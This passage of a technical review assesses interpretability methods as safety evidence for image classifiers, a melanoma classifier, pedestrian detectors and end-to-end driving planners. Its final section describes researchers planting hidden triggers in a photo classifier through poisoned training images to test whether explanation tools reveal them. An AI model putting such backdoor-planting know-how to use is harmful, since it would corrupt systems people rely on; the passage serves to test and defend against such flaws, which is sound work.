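A palm-tree neuron matters for the class "ox" only if the network uses it to recognise oxen. The team therefore traces the output score backwards through the network and calculates the share that passes through each neuron, called the neuron's relevance. Finally, the team charts the relevant neurons to show which ones match a valid description, a spurious one, both or neither.

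Fraunhofer HHI's claim that the method works "without human intervention" is true of the labelling, but people still write the lists and have to inspect the neurons that match nothing.

### Oxen, carts and palm trees

For "ox", the lists contained 16 valid descriptions, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and 19 spurious ones, such as "cart" and "savanna". The spurious list also included palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which the team had noticed by looking at neurons that matched none of the descriptions on an earlier list. All three appear with oxen in the photographs, which often show farmers ploughing with the animals.

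The chart showed relevant neurons for palm trees, Indian people and carts, as well as for horns and fur. To find out whether these cues could mislead the network, the team used an image generator to make pictures that contained the cues but were not meant to contain an ox. It then compared the network's ox scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. An AUC of 1 means the scores always separate the two groups, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

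With a single cue, the AUC was above 0.98. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, so a picture without an ox scored higher than a picture with one in about one pair out of eleven. "Ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of the cart pictures. A tester who tried the cues one at a time would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

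The team also tested VGG-16, an older network in which it had found neurons for carts and savanna but not for palm trees. Both networks had an AUC below 0.9 for a person pulling a cart across a savanna. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 was misled much more than VGG-16. This is better evidence for the method than the charts alone, because the team had predicted the difference from its internal analysis before observing it.

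An assessor could accept the result without trusting any neuron label, since anyone can run the pictures through the network again. It would be worth checking that none of the generated pictures contain an ox. A wrong label in the top five is also a weaker failure than a confident wrong answer. For a driving system, the equivalent would be a lead for testing, such as a suspicion that a detector reports pedestrians wherever a crossing, a bus stop and a pushchair appear together.

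### How much depends on the list

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 26 more ImageNet classes, using 12 to 16 valid descriptions for most of them. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched no valid description. The network used a neuron for snow to recognise shovels, one for children to recognise screwdrivers and one for Black people to recognise steel drums.

This finding shows only that some neurons outside the valid list contributed to each class. It doesn't show how many photographs the network got wrong because of them. The lists also reflect the choices of whoever wrote them. The valid descriptions for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", which partly describe the background. A snow neuron might therefore count as valid for foxes, although it counted against the network for shovels. A developer could get a clean audit by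 writing broad lists, so an assessor should ask who wrote them and whether that person had already seen the results.

The choice of second network also affects the outcome, because the audit can't separate concepts that the second network confuses, such as a rain cape and a tent. On the study's measure of how well labels fit neurons, where higher is better, SemanticLens scored between 0.49 and 0.54 depending on which of three versions of CLIP it used. CLIP-Dissect, an older labelling method, scored 0.59.

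Some networks are also harder to audit than others. VGG-16 has many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and the average of 30 unrelated crops doesn't match any description well. Its low match with the valid list is therefore partly a sign that the method can't interpret many of its neurons. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, had less clear neurons than ResNets. The team proposes measures of how clear a neuron's crops are, and these agreed fairly well with the judgments of people recruited online, with correlations above 0.74. An assessor could use such measures to decide whether an audit of a particular network is worth reading. Dreyer and colleagues note that the method would also work on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which should each respond to fewer unrelated things.

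The same search can reveal possible gaps in what a network has learned. The team found no neuron in ResNet50v2 for two breeds of cattle, Angus and Hereford, and suggested adding training data. The developers of a pedestrian detector could search for neurons that respond to wheelchairs and pushchairs. A network without a wheelchair neuron might still represent wheelchairs across many neurons, so the developers would have to test it on photographs of wheelchair users before drawing a conclusion.

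### A skin cancer classifier and two attempts to repair it

In the medical part of the study, a VGG-16 network decides whether a magnified image of a skin lesion shows melanoma. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. The team turned these signs into valid descriptions such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". The spurious list contained things that appear in such images for other reasons, including hairs, rulers, plasters, pen marks and reddened skin. The second network was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

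Many neurons matched the medical rule. But neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", and a neuron for measuring scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The test set contained no melanoma images with a plaster or reddened skin. If the training images were similar, the network could have learned that a plaster means the lesion is not a melanoma. That would be dangerous for a patient with a plaster and a melanoma.

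The team tried two repairs. In the first, it pruned 40 of the layer's 512 neurons because their labels were spurious. In the second, it retrained the network after deleting the training images that contained artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts onto random images, so that artefacts were no longer associated with either answer. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

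The repairs differed much more when the team added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images. The pruned network remained almost as sensitive to these artefacts as the original. Its accuracy on images without melanoma, for example, still dropped by over 20% with the red tint. Only retraining greatly reduced the artefacts' effect.

Everything that reaches the output passes through this layer, so the failure of pruning implies that the 472 remaining neurons still carried information about the tint. An assessor who had accepted the 40 labelled neurons as a complete list would have approved a repair that had little effect.

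The red tint also made the pruned network misclassify more of the images whose correct answer was "other". This was unexpected, because the relevance scores linked reddened skin to that answer, so the tint should have made it more likely. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may not imitate reddened skin well. Even so, an assessor should not assume that a relevance score gives the direction of an error.

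For a safety case, the useful evidence is the retrained network's performance on the altered images. The engineers used the audit to choose which artefacts to paste in, but they might have chosen much the same ones from the team's list of known artefacts in skin images, which came partly from earlier publications.

### Body parts in pedestrian detectors

The German project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") applied similar methods to driving, with pedestrian detection as its example. Carmakers, suppliers, technology companies and research institutes worked on it from summer 2019 until June 2022, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022). *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, 2022) describes the project's aim as finding the insufficiencies of a learned function, making them measurable and reducing them.

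Gesina Schwalbe and others at the supplier Continental contributed a technique called concept analysis. SemanticLens starts with a neuron and looks for a description, whereas concept analysis starts with something a person has named, such as a leg. The analyst collects images in which the legs are marked and trains a very simple classifier on the activations of one layer. For each position in the image, the classifier calculates

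probability of a leg = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations at that position and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w form a direction in the layer's activation space, and b is a constant. The classifier has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognise legs by itself even if the network had done nothing to pick them out. A good result shows that the layer contains information about legs, but not that the detector uses it.

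*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021), which the project partly funded, tested whether legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes could be read from the activations of three networks: two older, smaller image classifiers and Mask R-CNN, a large object detector. All of them could, except for hands and feet in the two classifiers, where the results were poor. The activation directions for hands and arms were similar, as were those for legs and feet. The direction for eyes was the most distinct.

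An earlier version of the technique produced overlap scores below 0.05 for parts of objects, which a classifier could get by marking the whole image as a leg. Schwalbe got much better scores by changing how the simple classifier was trained, without changing the networks. Anyone who relied on the earlier scores would have concluded that the networks did not represent body parts, when in fact the analysis was at fault.

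Schwalbe also tested whether the networks represent near and distant people differently, and found that they mostly don't. A classifier trained only on people of one size often did no better on that size than one trained on all sizes. The classifiers' directions were also similar, though those for distant people differed most. This offers limited reassurance for a safety argument because "distant" here means a person who fills at least a fifth of the height of a square image. With a 60-degree camera, someone 1.7 metres tall appears that large at about seven metres. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has to detect pedestrians at 80 metres, where a person would fill less than 2% of the image's height, and Schwalbe excluded people that small.

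### How stable the directions are

An assessor would want a second analyst to get the same answer. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested this for heads, torsos and legs in three object detectors. They trained each simple classifier 15 times from different starting points, then multiplied the average similarity of the 15 resulting directions by an accuracy score for telling the body parts apart. A product of 1 would mean perfect agreement and perfect accuracy.

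In the detector SSD, the result rose from 0.65 in the earliest layer tested to 0.91 in the sixth, then fell to 0.80 in the last. The low early figure makes sense because early layers mostly represent colours and textures, and a leg is more complex.

The way the team analyzed the activations mattered even more. In the first layer tested in YOLOv5, a relative of SMIRK's detector, the result was 0.73 when the team averaged the activations over the whole image and 0.20 when it kept every position separate. Depending on this choice, an analyst could report that the same layer represents body parts fairly reliably or hardly at all. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend averaging by default, using at least 40 to 60 example images for each concept, and checking stability before any safety-critical use.

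The test was easier than recognising body parts in a street scene. The team cut out patches of heads, torsos and legs from photographs and pasted them onto random noise, and the classifiers only had to tell each body part from the other two. A direction that separates legs from heads on a noisy background might not separate legs from tree trunks or bollards. An assessor could use the study to reject an analysis that reports a single run at a single layer, but not to conclude that a detector recognises legs on the road.

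### When the analysis takes the shortcut

The simple classifiers learn from examples, so they can pick up shortcuts of their own. If nearly all the example photographs of legs also show pavement, the analyst may find a direction that partly represents pavement and label it "leg". Ablating that direction would remove information about both legs and pavement, and the analyst would draw the wrong conclusion from the change in output.

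*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in seven networks for more than 50 kinds of object. The researchers pasted each object onto new backgrounds and checked how well the classifiers still marked it. The table shows how the overlap score changes on crosswalk and highway backgrounds, compared with randomly chosen ones. The first method trains one classifier on all the example images, and the second trains one for each image and averages their directions.

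| Object | One classifier for all images | Average of single-image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3% | +1.9% |
| Bicycle | +0.3% | +4.3% |
| Bus | −3.4% | −0.7% |
| Car | −6.8% | −2.5% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −5.3% |

Schwalbe and colleagues describe the losses on road scenes as alarming. For people, however, the effect is small, and whether it is a loss or a gain depends on the method. The results for street signs are more worrying because street signs normally appear on roads. Backgrounds full of machinery caused much larger losses, such as 35% for bicycles and 38% for boats with the first method.

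The study also offers a way to find the source of a bias, which is to retrain the simple classifier on examples with random backgrounds. If the loss disappears, it came from the examples. If it remains, the network itself may mix the object with its surroundings, which would be worth testing. One new background per image and one late layer were enough for useful results, so an assessor could reasonably expect any concept analysis to include this check. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether someone could use the biases they found to construct images on which the networks fail.

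### Checking a detector against a rule

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022), also partly funded by KI Absicherung, is the most direct attempt to use concept analysis in a safety argument. It starts from the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If a detector's activations indicate an arm somewhere but the detector reports no person there, it has probably missed someone.

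Let a be the strength of the evidence for a body part at some position, and b the strength of the detector's report of a person there, both between 0 and 1. In one version of the method, the alarm at that position is

a(1 − b).

When a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the alarm is 0.72. If the detector reports the person and b is 0.9, the alarm drops to 0.08. Once the simple classifiers exist, the calculation needs no labels, so it could run while the car is driving.

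Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested the rule on Mask R-CNN and a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, and proposed three uses for it. The first is to find unusual failures by looking at the images that break the rule most clearly. In these images, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, while Mask R-CNN confused features of people with those of animals and puppets. In ISO 21448 terms, a partly hidden face is a candidate triggering condition, which developers can test with new photographs.

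Assessors can also compare detectors by how consistently they follow the rule. Mask R-CNN scored 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.977. These scores are not success rates, because the rule holds automatically wherever there is no sign of a body part, and every patch of empty sky therefore raises the score.

The remaining use is as a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the detector's output should not be trusted. For individual pixels, the alarm level was higher at a missed person than elsewhere about 83% to 85% of the time. The monitor was much less reliable for whole images, scoring 70% for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 50%. With one setting, it caught at least 98% of the images in which EfficientDet had missed someone, and 60% of its alarms were right. However, the published results imply that more than half of the images contained such a miss, so an alarm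 on every image would have been right almost as often. A stricter setting was more informative because 95% of its alarms were right, but it caught only about a tenth of the images with a missed person.

The monitor also works only if the network represents some part of the person it fails to report. If a rain cape hides the limbs so well that no layer represents them, a and b are both close to zero and the monitor raises no alarm. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear.

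Researchers can find similar weaknesses without examining a network's internals. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often pedestrian detectors miss people in different poses and with different joints hidden. Hidden knees, hips and ankles mattered most, with an average detection gap of 21.1%, compared with 4.7% for eyes, ears and noses. Pedestrians standing with their legs together were also harder to detect than those in mid-stride. These results are compatible with the finding about faces because they concern different detectors, but they show that a weakness found in one network can't be assumed in another.

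### From KI Absicherung to Safe AI Engineering

fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the project's goal as an exemplary argument and process chain for assuring a complex AI function. Concept analysis could contribute to such an argument by suggesting insufficiencies, and the score for a rule could then show whether a repair had worked. The published experiments support the first role better than the second, since they found specific failures but did not show that a higher score means fewer missed pedestrians on the road.

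The researchers differ on how much the standards demand. In 2021, Schwalbe cited ISO 26262 and called quantitative insight into a network's inner representation mandatory for automated driving. In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues wrote that the same standard recommends manual inspectability. A developer who cites this work in a safety case would be wise to rely on the weaker wording.

A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, again uses pedestrian detection as its example. According to DLR's *Safe AI Engineering*, the German economics ministry funds the project, which has 24 partners and aims to cover the whole life cycle of an AI function, including standardised training and validation data. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists the limited traceability of AI decisions as one problem to solve, and describes three use cases of increasing complexity that use both real and synthetic data.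 IAA Transportation's *Expert Event* advertised a demonstration of the project's methods at the 2026 trade fair but gave no results.

The project is well placed to measure how often analysts miss planted flaws, because it has a detector, a safety argument and the data in one place. The earlier experiments did not report this rate, so an assessor cannot yet determine how much an audit that finds no flaws should count as evidence.

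## Experiments inside driving models

An end-to-end driving model plans a path from camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, without a separate detector. *Driving the Wrong Way* points out that this removes the interfaces where engineers used to test each module.

Testers could not check such a model against SMIRK's accuracy requirement, because its output does not identify pedestrians. They can check only the planned path, which may reveal little about perception. For example, the car should usually drive on when a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement, so a model that had overlooked the pedestrian would plan the same path as one that had detected the pedestrian.

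Most path tests are also open-loop, which means that the model plans from a recording that continues unchanged whatever the model plans. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, which affects what the camera records next. A model that steers slightly too far left can do well in an open-loop test, because every new frame still shows the road from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, its errors could add up until the camera recorded views unlike any in the training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can do well on open-loop benchmarks using only the car's past motion.

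### Tracing a score back to features

Motzkus and Bernhard, funded by the Safe AI Engineering project, examined a planner called GTRS, which scores a set of candidate paths and chooses the best. Separate output heads predict whether a path will avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey traffic lights and make progress. The researchers placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 features directly before these heads and looked for circuits, the internal parts and connections that produce a particular behaviour.

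The standard experiment for finding circuits is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but replaces one internal activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to cause the change. For a planner, the two inputs could be the same junction with a red light and with a green light. If copying a feature from the red-light run made the planner stop at the green light, that feature would be enough to cause a stop.

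Motzkus and Bernhard used a version that needs no second image. They replaced a feature with its average over the data and measured how much each head's score changed, which amounts to an ablation. This takes a separate run for every feature, so they began with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects on a score at once:

estimated effect = (slope of the score with respect to the feature) × (the feature's value − its average).

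Suppose a feature has the value 0.8 in some scene and averages 0.2, and the slope of the traffic-light score is −0.5. The estimated effect is −0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.3. If the score levels off between 0.2 and 0.8, the exact experiment might give only −0.1.

The estimate can also be too low. The researchers ran the exact experiment only on the features with the largest estimates, so they may have missed features whose effects were underestimated. Underestimates are likely in the traffic-light head, because it gives its maximum score whenever the scene contains no traffic light. Near a maximum, the slope can be almost zero even if removing the feature would lower the score a lot. Motzkus and Bernhard also point out that several heads give high scores for the absence of a violation, while attribution methods work best on positive evidence, so they suggest that future planners should predict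 violations instead.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

One group of features responds to a vehicle in front of the car. These features influence the collision scores, as they should, and their influence grows for paths that would hit the vehicle. But they also influence all the other heads, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner has learned that a vehicle close ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light.

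In SOTIF terms, this is a potential functional insufficiency, and a red light on an empty road could be its triggering condition. The planner scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance, so the problem did not show up in the benchmark results.

For a safety case, the finding is a reason to investigate further. It shows that the features change the traffic-light score, but not that they change it enough to send the car through a red light. The study also reports no test on red lights without a vehicle ahead. The researchers calculated the circuit from the ten examples that activated each feature most strongly, where the feature's influence may be unusually large. The circuit covers only the last step, from features to scores, so it doesn't show how the network recognises a vehicle in the camera image.

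### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve the planner by setting features 177, 59 and 71 to zero. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The researchers then scored the planner again on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

| Measure (higher is better) | All features | Three features removed |
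|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner also beat the original planner without the autoencoder, which had an overall score of 0.524. It did so by driving more cautiously, choosing moderate paths over risky ones that made more progress. An engineer might get a similar result without knowing anything about the features, by giving the progress score less weight. The study doesn't include that comparison.

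It is also unclear whether the result would hold on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends confirming such effects on held-out examples and adding control interventions on unrelated parts of the network. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation set but don't state which scenes they used to choose the three features. If they used the evaluation scenes, some of the improvement may come from choosing features that happened to suit those scenes. They also don't report the effect of removing three other features.

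That control matters because the score is sensitive to disturbances unrelated to particular features. The researchers trained five autoencoders of the same type but different sizes. Inserting each one into the planner, without removing anything, gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552. This range of 0.134 is almost twice the edited planner's advantage over the original. With one of the five inserted, the planner scored higher than the original, although that autoencoder only copied the activations imperfectly.

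### A rear camera with no effect

The study's simplest finding is that when the researchers removed the rear camera's image from a second planner, iPAD, the features didn't change. They also found no measurable slope linking the camera to the planner's output. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the planner could do without the camera or would need special training to use it, and they suspect that other models trained on the same data have the same weakness.

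A safety case that listed the rear camera as protection against vehicles approaching from behind would be wrong about this planner. The planner's driving score would not reveal the mistake, because the planner can apparently do well on the benchmark without using that camera. A tester could find the mistake without a sparse autoencoder by switching off each camera in turn and checking whether the planned path changes. An assessor could reasonably ask for this test on any end-to-end model.

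### How much the features depend on the image

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner, which uses only a front camera, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. They trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo data set of rare and difficult situations. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 384 features each and analyzed the autoencoder closest to the planner's output.

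Features that tend to be active together formed four groups. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy overall and 86.4% for right turns. The instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so this shows that the network retained this information, not that it computed where the car should go. The researchers matched the groups to instructions on the same validation scenes they used to measure accuracy, though with only four groups this probably made little difference. The groups also separated slow from fast driving, but speed is an input too.

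Before grouping the features, the researchers excluded 125 of the 384 because they were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for a reliable correlation. This makes sense statistically, but someone looking for unknown hazards would want to examine these rare features, which probably include any feature the planner has for people in rain capes.

A more informative experiment measured how much the features depend on the image. The team ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two versions of the past motion, either stopped or moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

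| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |
| Route instruction, past motion and their combination | 67.0% |

About two-thirds of the variation did not come from the camera images. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a planner should respond strongly to an instruction to turn left. The shares also depend on which inputs the team chose. A stopped car differs greatly from a moving one, while many of the images may show similar roads. A developer who wants to claim that a model drives by looking at the road could still use this experiment to measure how much the model relies on the camera, and could repeat the experiment on the planned paths without an autoencoder.

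### Edited images and steered features

The team next used software to edit the images in 615 scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. They kept the other inputs fixed and recorded which features responded. In one scene, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop and strongly affected a few features.

If those features caused the stop, amplifying them should make the car brake in an unedited scene. The researchers tried this with the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Some individual features did much better. Amplifying feature 137, for instance, increased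 braking in all 64 scenes tested.

These results show the risk of labelling a feature by the scenes in which it is active. Across 270 features, the team compared each feature's natural association with braking to the effect of amplifying it. The two had the same sign for 56.7% of the features. For path curvature, they agreed for only 40.3%, worse than guessing. An analyst who finds a feature that is active whenever the car brakes therefore has little reason to assume that it causes braking.

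The edits also sometimes made unintended changes. In one scene, the software added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars, so any change in the features could have come from the missing cars rather than the sign. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign hardly shortened the planned path, a possible failure to stop that anyone could find by looking at the path.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths, which reduced its error by 3.44%. A correction based on the raw activations reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the autoencoder. All of the team's tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether a feature that adds a little braking to one plan would bring a car to a smooth stop or make it brake and release repeatedly as the model replans.

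### Preventing collisions in simulation

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied three larger networks called driving world models, which plan a path and predict how a scene will develop. They trained dictionaries for three layers in each model. Each dictionary consists of blocks that have four directions instead of one, so a block for cars can represent differences between cars as well as how strongly a car is present.

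To find out what the blocks stand for, the team compared them with 300 road images labelled automatically using other networks and map data. It used 232 images to find the best block for each type of object and 66 to test the choice. It scored the overlap between the block's activity and the labelled region from 0 to 1. For one version of the dictionary, the average was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights are small, so they may share a patch of the image with other things. But a developer couldn't use a block with a score of 0.05 to argue that the model represents traffic lights. There were no labels for pedestrians, so the comparison can't show whether the models represent them.

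The team then looked for simulated crashes and tried to prevent them by editing blocks. For the main demonstration, the team chose two scenes in which the model SimWAM planned a path into a truck. In one scene, adding activity within a block associated with cars slowed the car's approach and avoided the crash. In the other, removing a block associated with roads made the car slow down and pass the truck with more room. Both edits worked in three runs with different random noise.

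The controls for the first scene are better than in most such work. Intervening on three random directions within the same block did not prevent the crash, and restoring the original activity brought the crash back. In the second scene, one of three random alternatives also avoided the crash, so that result is less specific.

Two details count against the interpretation that the model had underestimated the first truck and the edit corrected its perception. The team had used another scene to choose the direction, and chose it because it made the car slow down. The edit also worked when the team applied it only outside the part of the image that contained the truck. Both edits were also very large, at more than ten times the size of the layer's original activity in the first scene and about two and a half times in the second. Changes this large can put a network into a state that no real scene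 would produce.

In a wider set of 16 selected crashes, including the same two scenes, 11 edits avoided contact in all three runs, and six of them also passed every driving-quality check each time. The team had searched for edits on these same scenes. Each test was a single four-second plan with no replanning, and other road users didn't react. Only road trials, such as those of the planner CW-Net, include all of those reactions.

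### Changing the scene instead of the network

Other researchers study the same kind of model mainly by editing its input. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from images of 210 scenes and gave the edited images to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines vision, language and driving. Removing red traffic lights changed the model's path much more than removing green ones, which is reassuring, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

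An assessor should be cautious about the racket result. When the team repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. The team had also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model wasn't running under its normal conditions.

Panda and colleagues also measured the activity that passes from the model's language component to the component that draws the path. About 17% of the removals changed this activity by less than the median but changed the path's accuracy by more than the median. They account for about a third of the removals with above-median changes in accuracy. A developer who monitored only this activity would therefore miss many cases in which an object affects the path.

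*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of whether a model responds to a pedestrian. The researchers delete the pedestrian from the scene and measure how far the planned path moves, then restore the pedestrian, re-light the scene as night and measure again. A model that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should respond much more to the deletion. If the car in the recording was standing still, they also run the test as though it were moving at 4 or 8 metres per second, so that the pedestrian is on its planned path and overlooking them would matter. A separate detector, used to check the edits, found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after deletion and in 89.9% after re-lighting. The test restores part of what module tests used to provide, without requiring access to the network's internals.

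Internal analysis revealed more in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which included closed-loop simulation. The models receive a map and the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the study concerns prediction and planning, not perception. The team trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, models that drove well in simulation often registered the critical vehicle too late.

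When Jeon and colleagues corrected the wrong predictions inside a model, the plan they read from its activations became safer. This result suggests what went wrong and what to improve, whereas a simulated near-collision shows only that something went wrong. However, the plan is also a reading from a classifier, not the path the car drove. In a purely behavioural experiment in the same study, randomly removing other vehicles made the models drive worse, although the emptier road should have been easier. The models probably used those vehicles as cues for something else.

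### Unexplained activity and missing failure rates

The three studies that trained dictionaries differ in how much of the network they account for. The table compares their main findings, with an assessment of whether a simpler test could have produced them.

| Study | Main finding | Could a simpler test find it? | Activity left unreconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motzkus and Bernhard | Features for a car ahead influence the traffic-light score | Yes, if someone already suspected it | 0.5% at one layer |
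| Motzkus and Bernhard | The rear camera has no measurable effect | Yes, by switching the camera off | Not reported for this planner |
| Gagvani and colleagues | Two-thirds of the variation in features does not depend on the image | Partly, by exchanging inputs and comparing paths | Not reported |
| Tao and colleagues | Edits to car and road blocks prevent selected crashes | No, but ordinary simulation had already found the crashes | 14% to 33%, depending on the model |

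Inserting the autoencoder that left only 0.5% unexplained lowered the planner's driving score by about 5%, so a small unexplained remainder can matter a lot for driving. A better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a better driving score. The planner scored 0.485 with an autoencoder that left 3.5% unexplained, but 0.418 with one that left 1.9%. These percentages describe only the layer each autoencoder was attached to, and reconstructing a layer's activity doesn't mean we understand it. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

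The dictionaries failed to reconstruct an average of 25% of the activity in Tao and colleagues' models and 44% of the change in activity from one moment to the next. A driving model needs to represent change, such as a pedestrian who starts to walk, so the second figure may be more relevant to safety. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Gagvani and colleagues report training the same dictionary more than once, so it is unclear whether a second run would find the same features.

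None of the studies produces a failure rate that a developer could put in a safety case. Motzkus and Bernhard's collision score comes closest, but it covers short plans in benchmark scenes, not miles of driving. Tao and colleagues searched more than 75,000 scenes per model for crashes but report only the selected cases, not how many crashes they found, which would have given a rate for those scenes. As with the audits of image recognition networks, nobody planted known flaws to measure how often the analysis would find them.

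Following up a lead with ordinary tests could still produce a failure rate. The developers of GTRS could collect 300 images of red lights, edit out any vehicle ahead, and count how often the planner chooses a path through the junction. If it never did, the failure-free formula would support a failure rate below 1% for such images, provided they resemble the red lights the car will meet.

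## Tests of whether the interpretability methods can be trusted

An assessor needs to know how often a method that looks for shortcuts in a network misses one that exists, and how often it reports one that doesn't. Researchers can't measure these error rates on ordinary networks, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts those networks use. They have therefore chosen a shortcut themselves, trained networks to rely on it, and checked whether an explanation would reveal it.

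### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three image tasks: judging age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a network used the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the class that had carried it in training. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

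One study compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means the two look identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps from the faulty network, which relied on the tag, scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they highlighted the tag. But heatmaps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not be confident that the network relied on it. When the cue was a blur, none of the heatmaps reliably revealed it.

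The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds. Some saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were heatmaps, the training images that most influenced an answer, or the output of TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept affects the answer. TCAV is related to the concept analysis that German researchers applied to pedestrian detectors. The team warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

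| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation without a warning rated the faulty network lower, but their median rating of 3 was not a rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave it a median rating below the midpoint. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone names, so it is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding an unknown hazardous scenario.

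*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But even if explanations of faulty and sound networks differ, an assessor usually has no sound version of the network for comparison.

### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network that classifies photographs. For each trigger, they altered or relabelled between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 training images so that the network learned to give a particular wrong label when the trigger appeared. Four triggers were small pictures, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. A small picture of a smiling emoji made the network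 label the photograph "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork anywhere in the photograph made it choose "cicada" 31% of the time. Accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of the triggers.

The team first gave 16 heatmap methods images that contained a trigger. Most were little or no better at locating it than a simple program that marks edges. The team then tried nine methods that need no such images because they generate or search for pictures that make the network more likely to give the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people used the resulting pictures to try to pick the real trigger from eight options.

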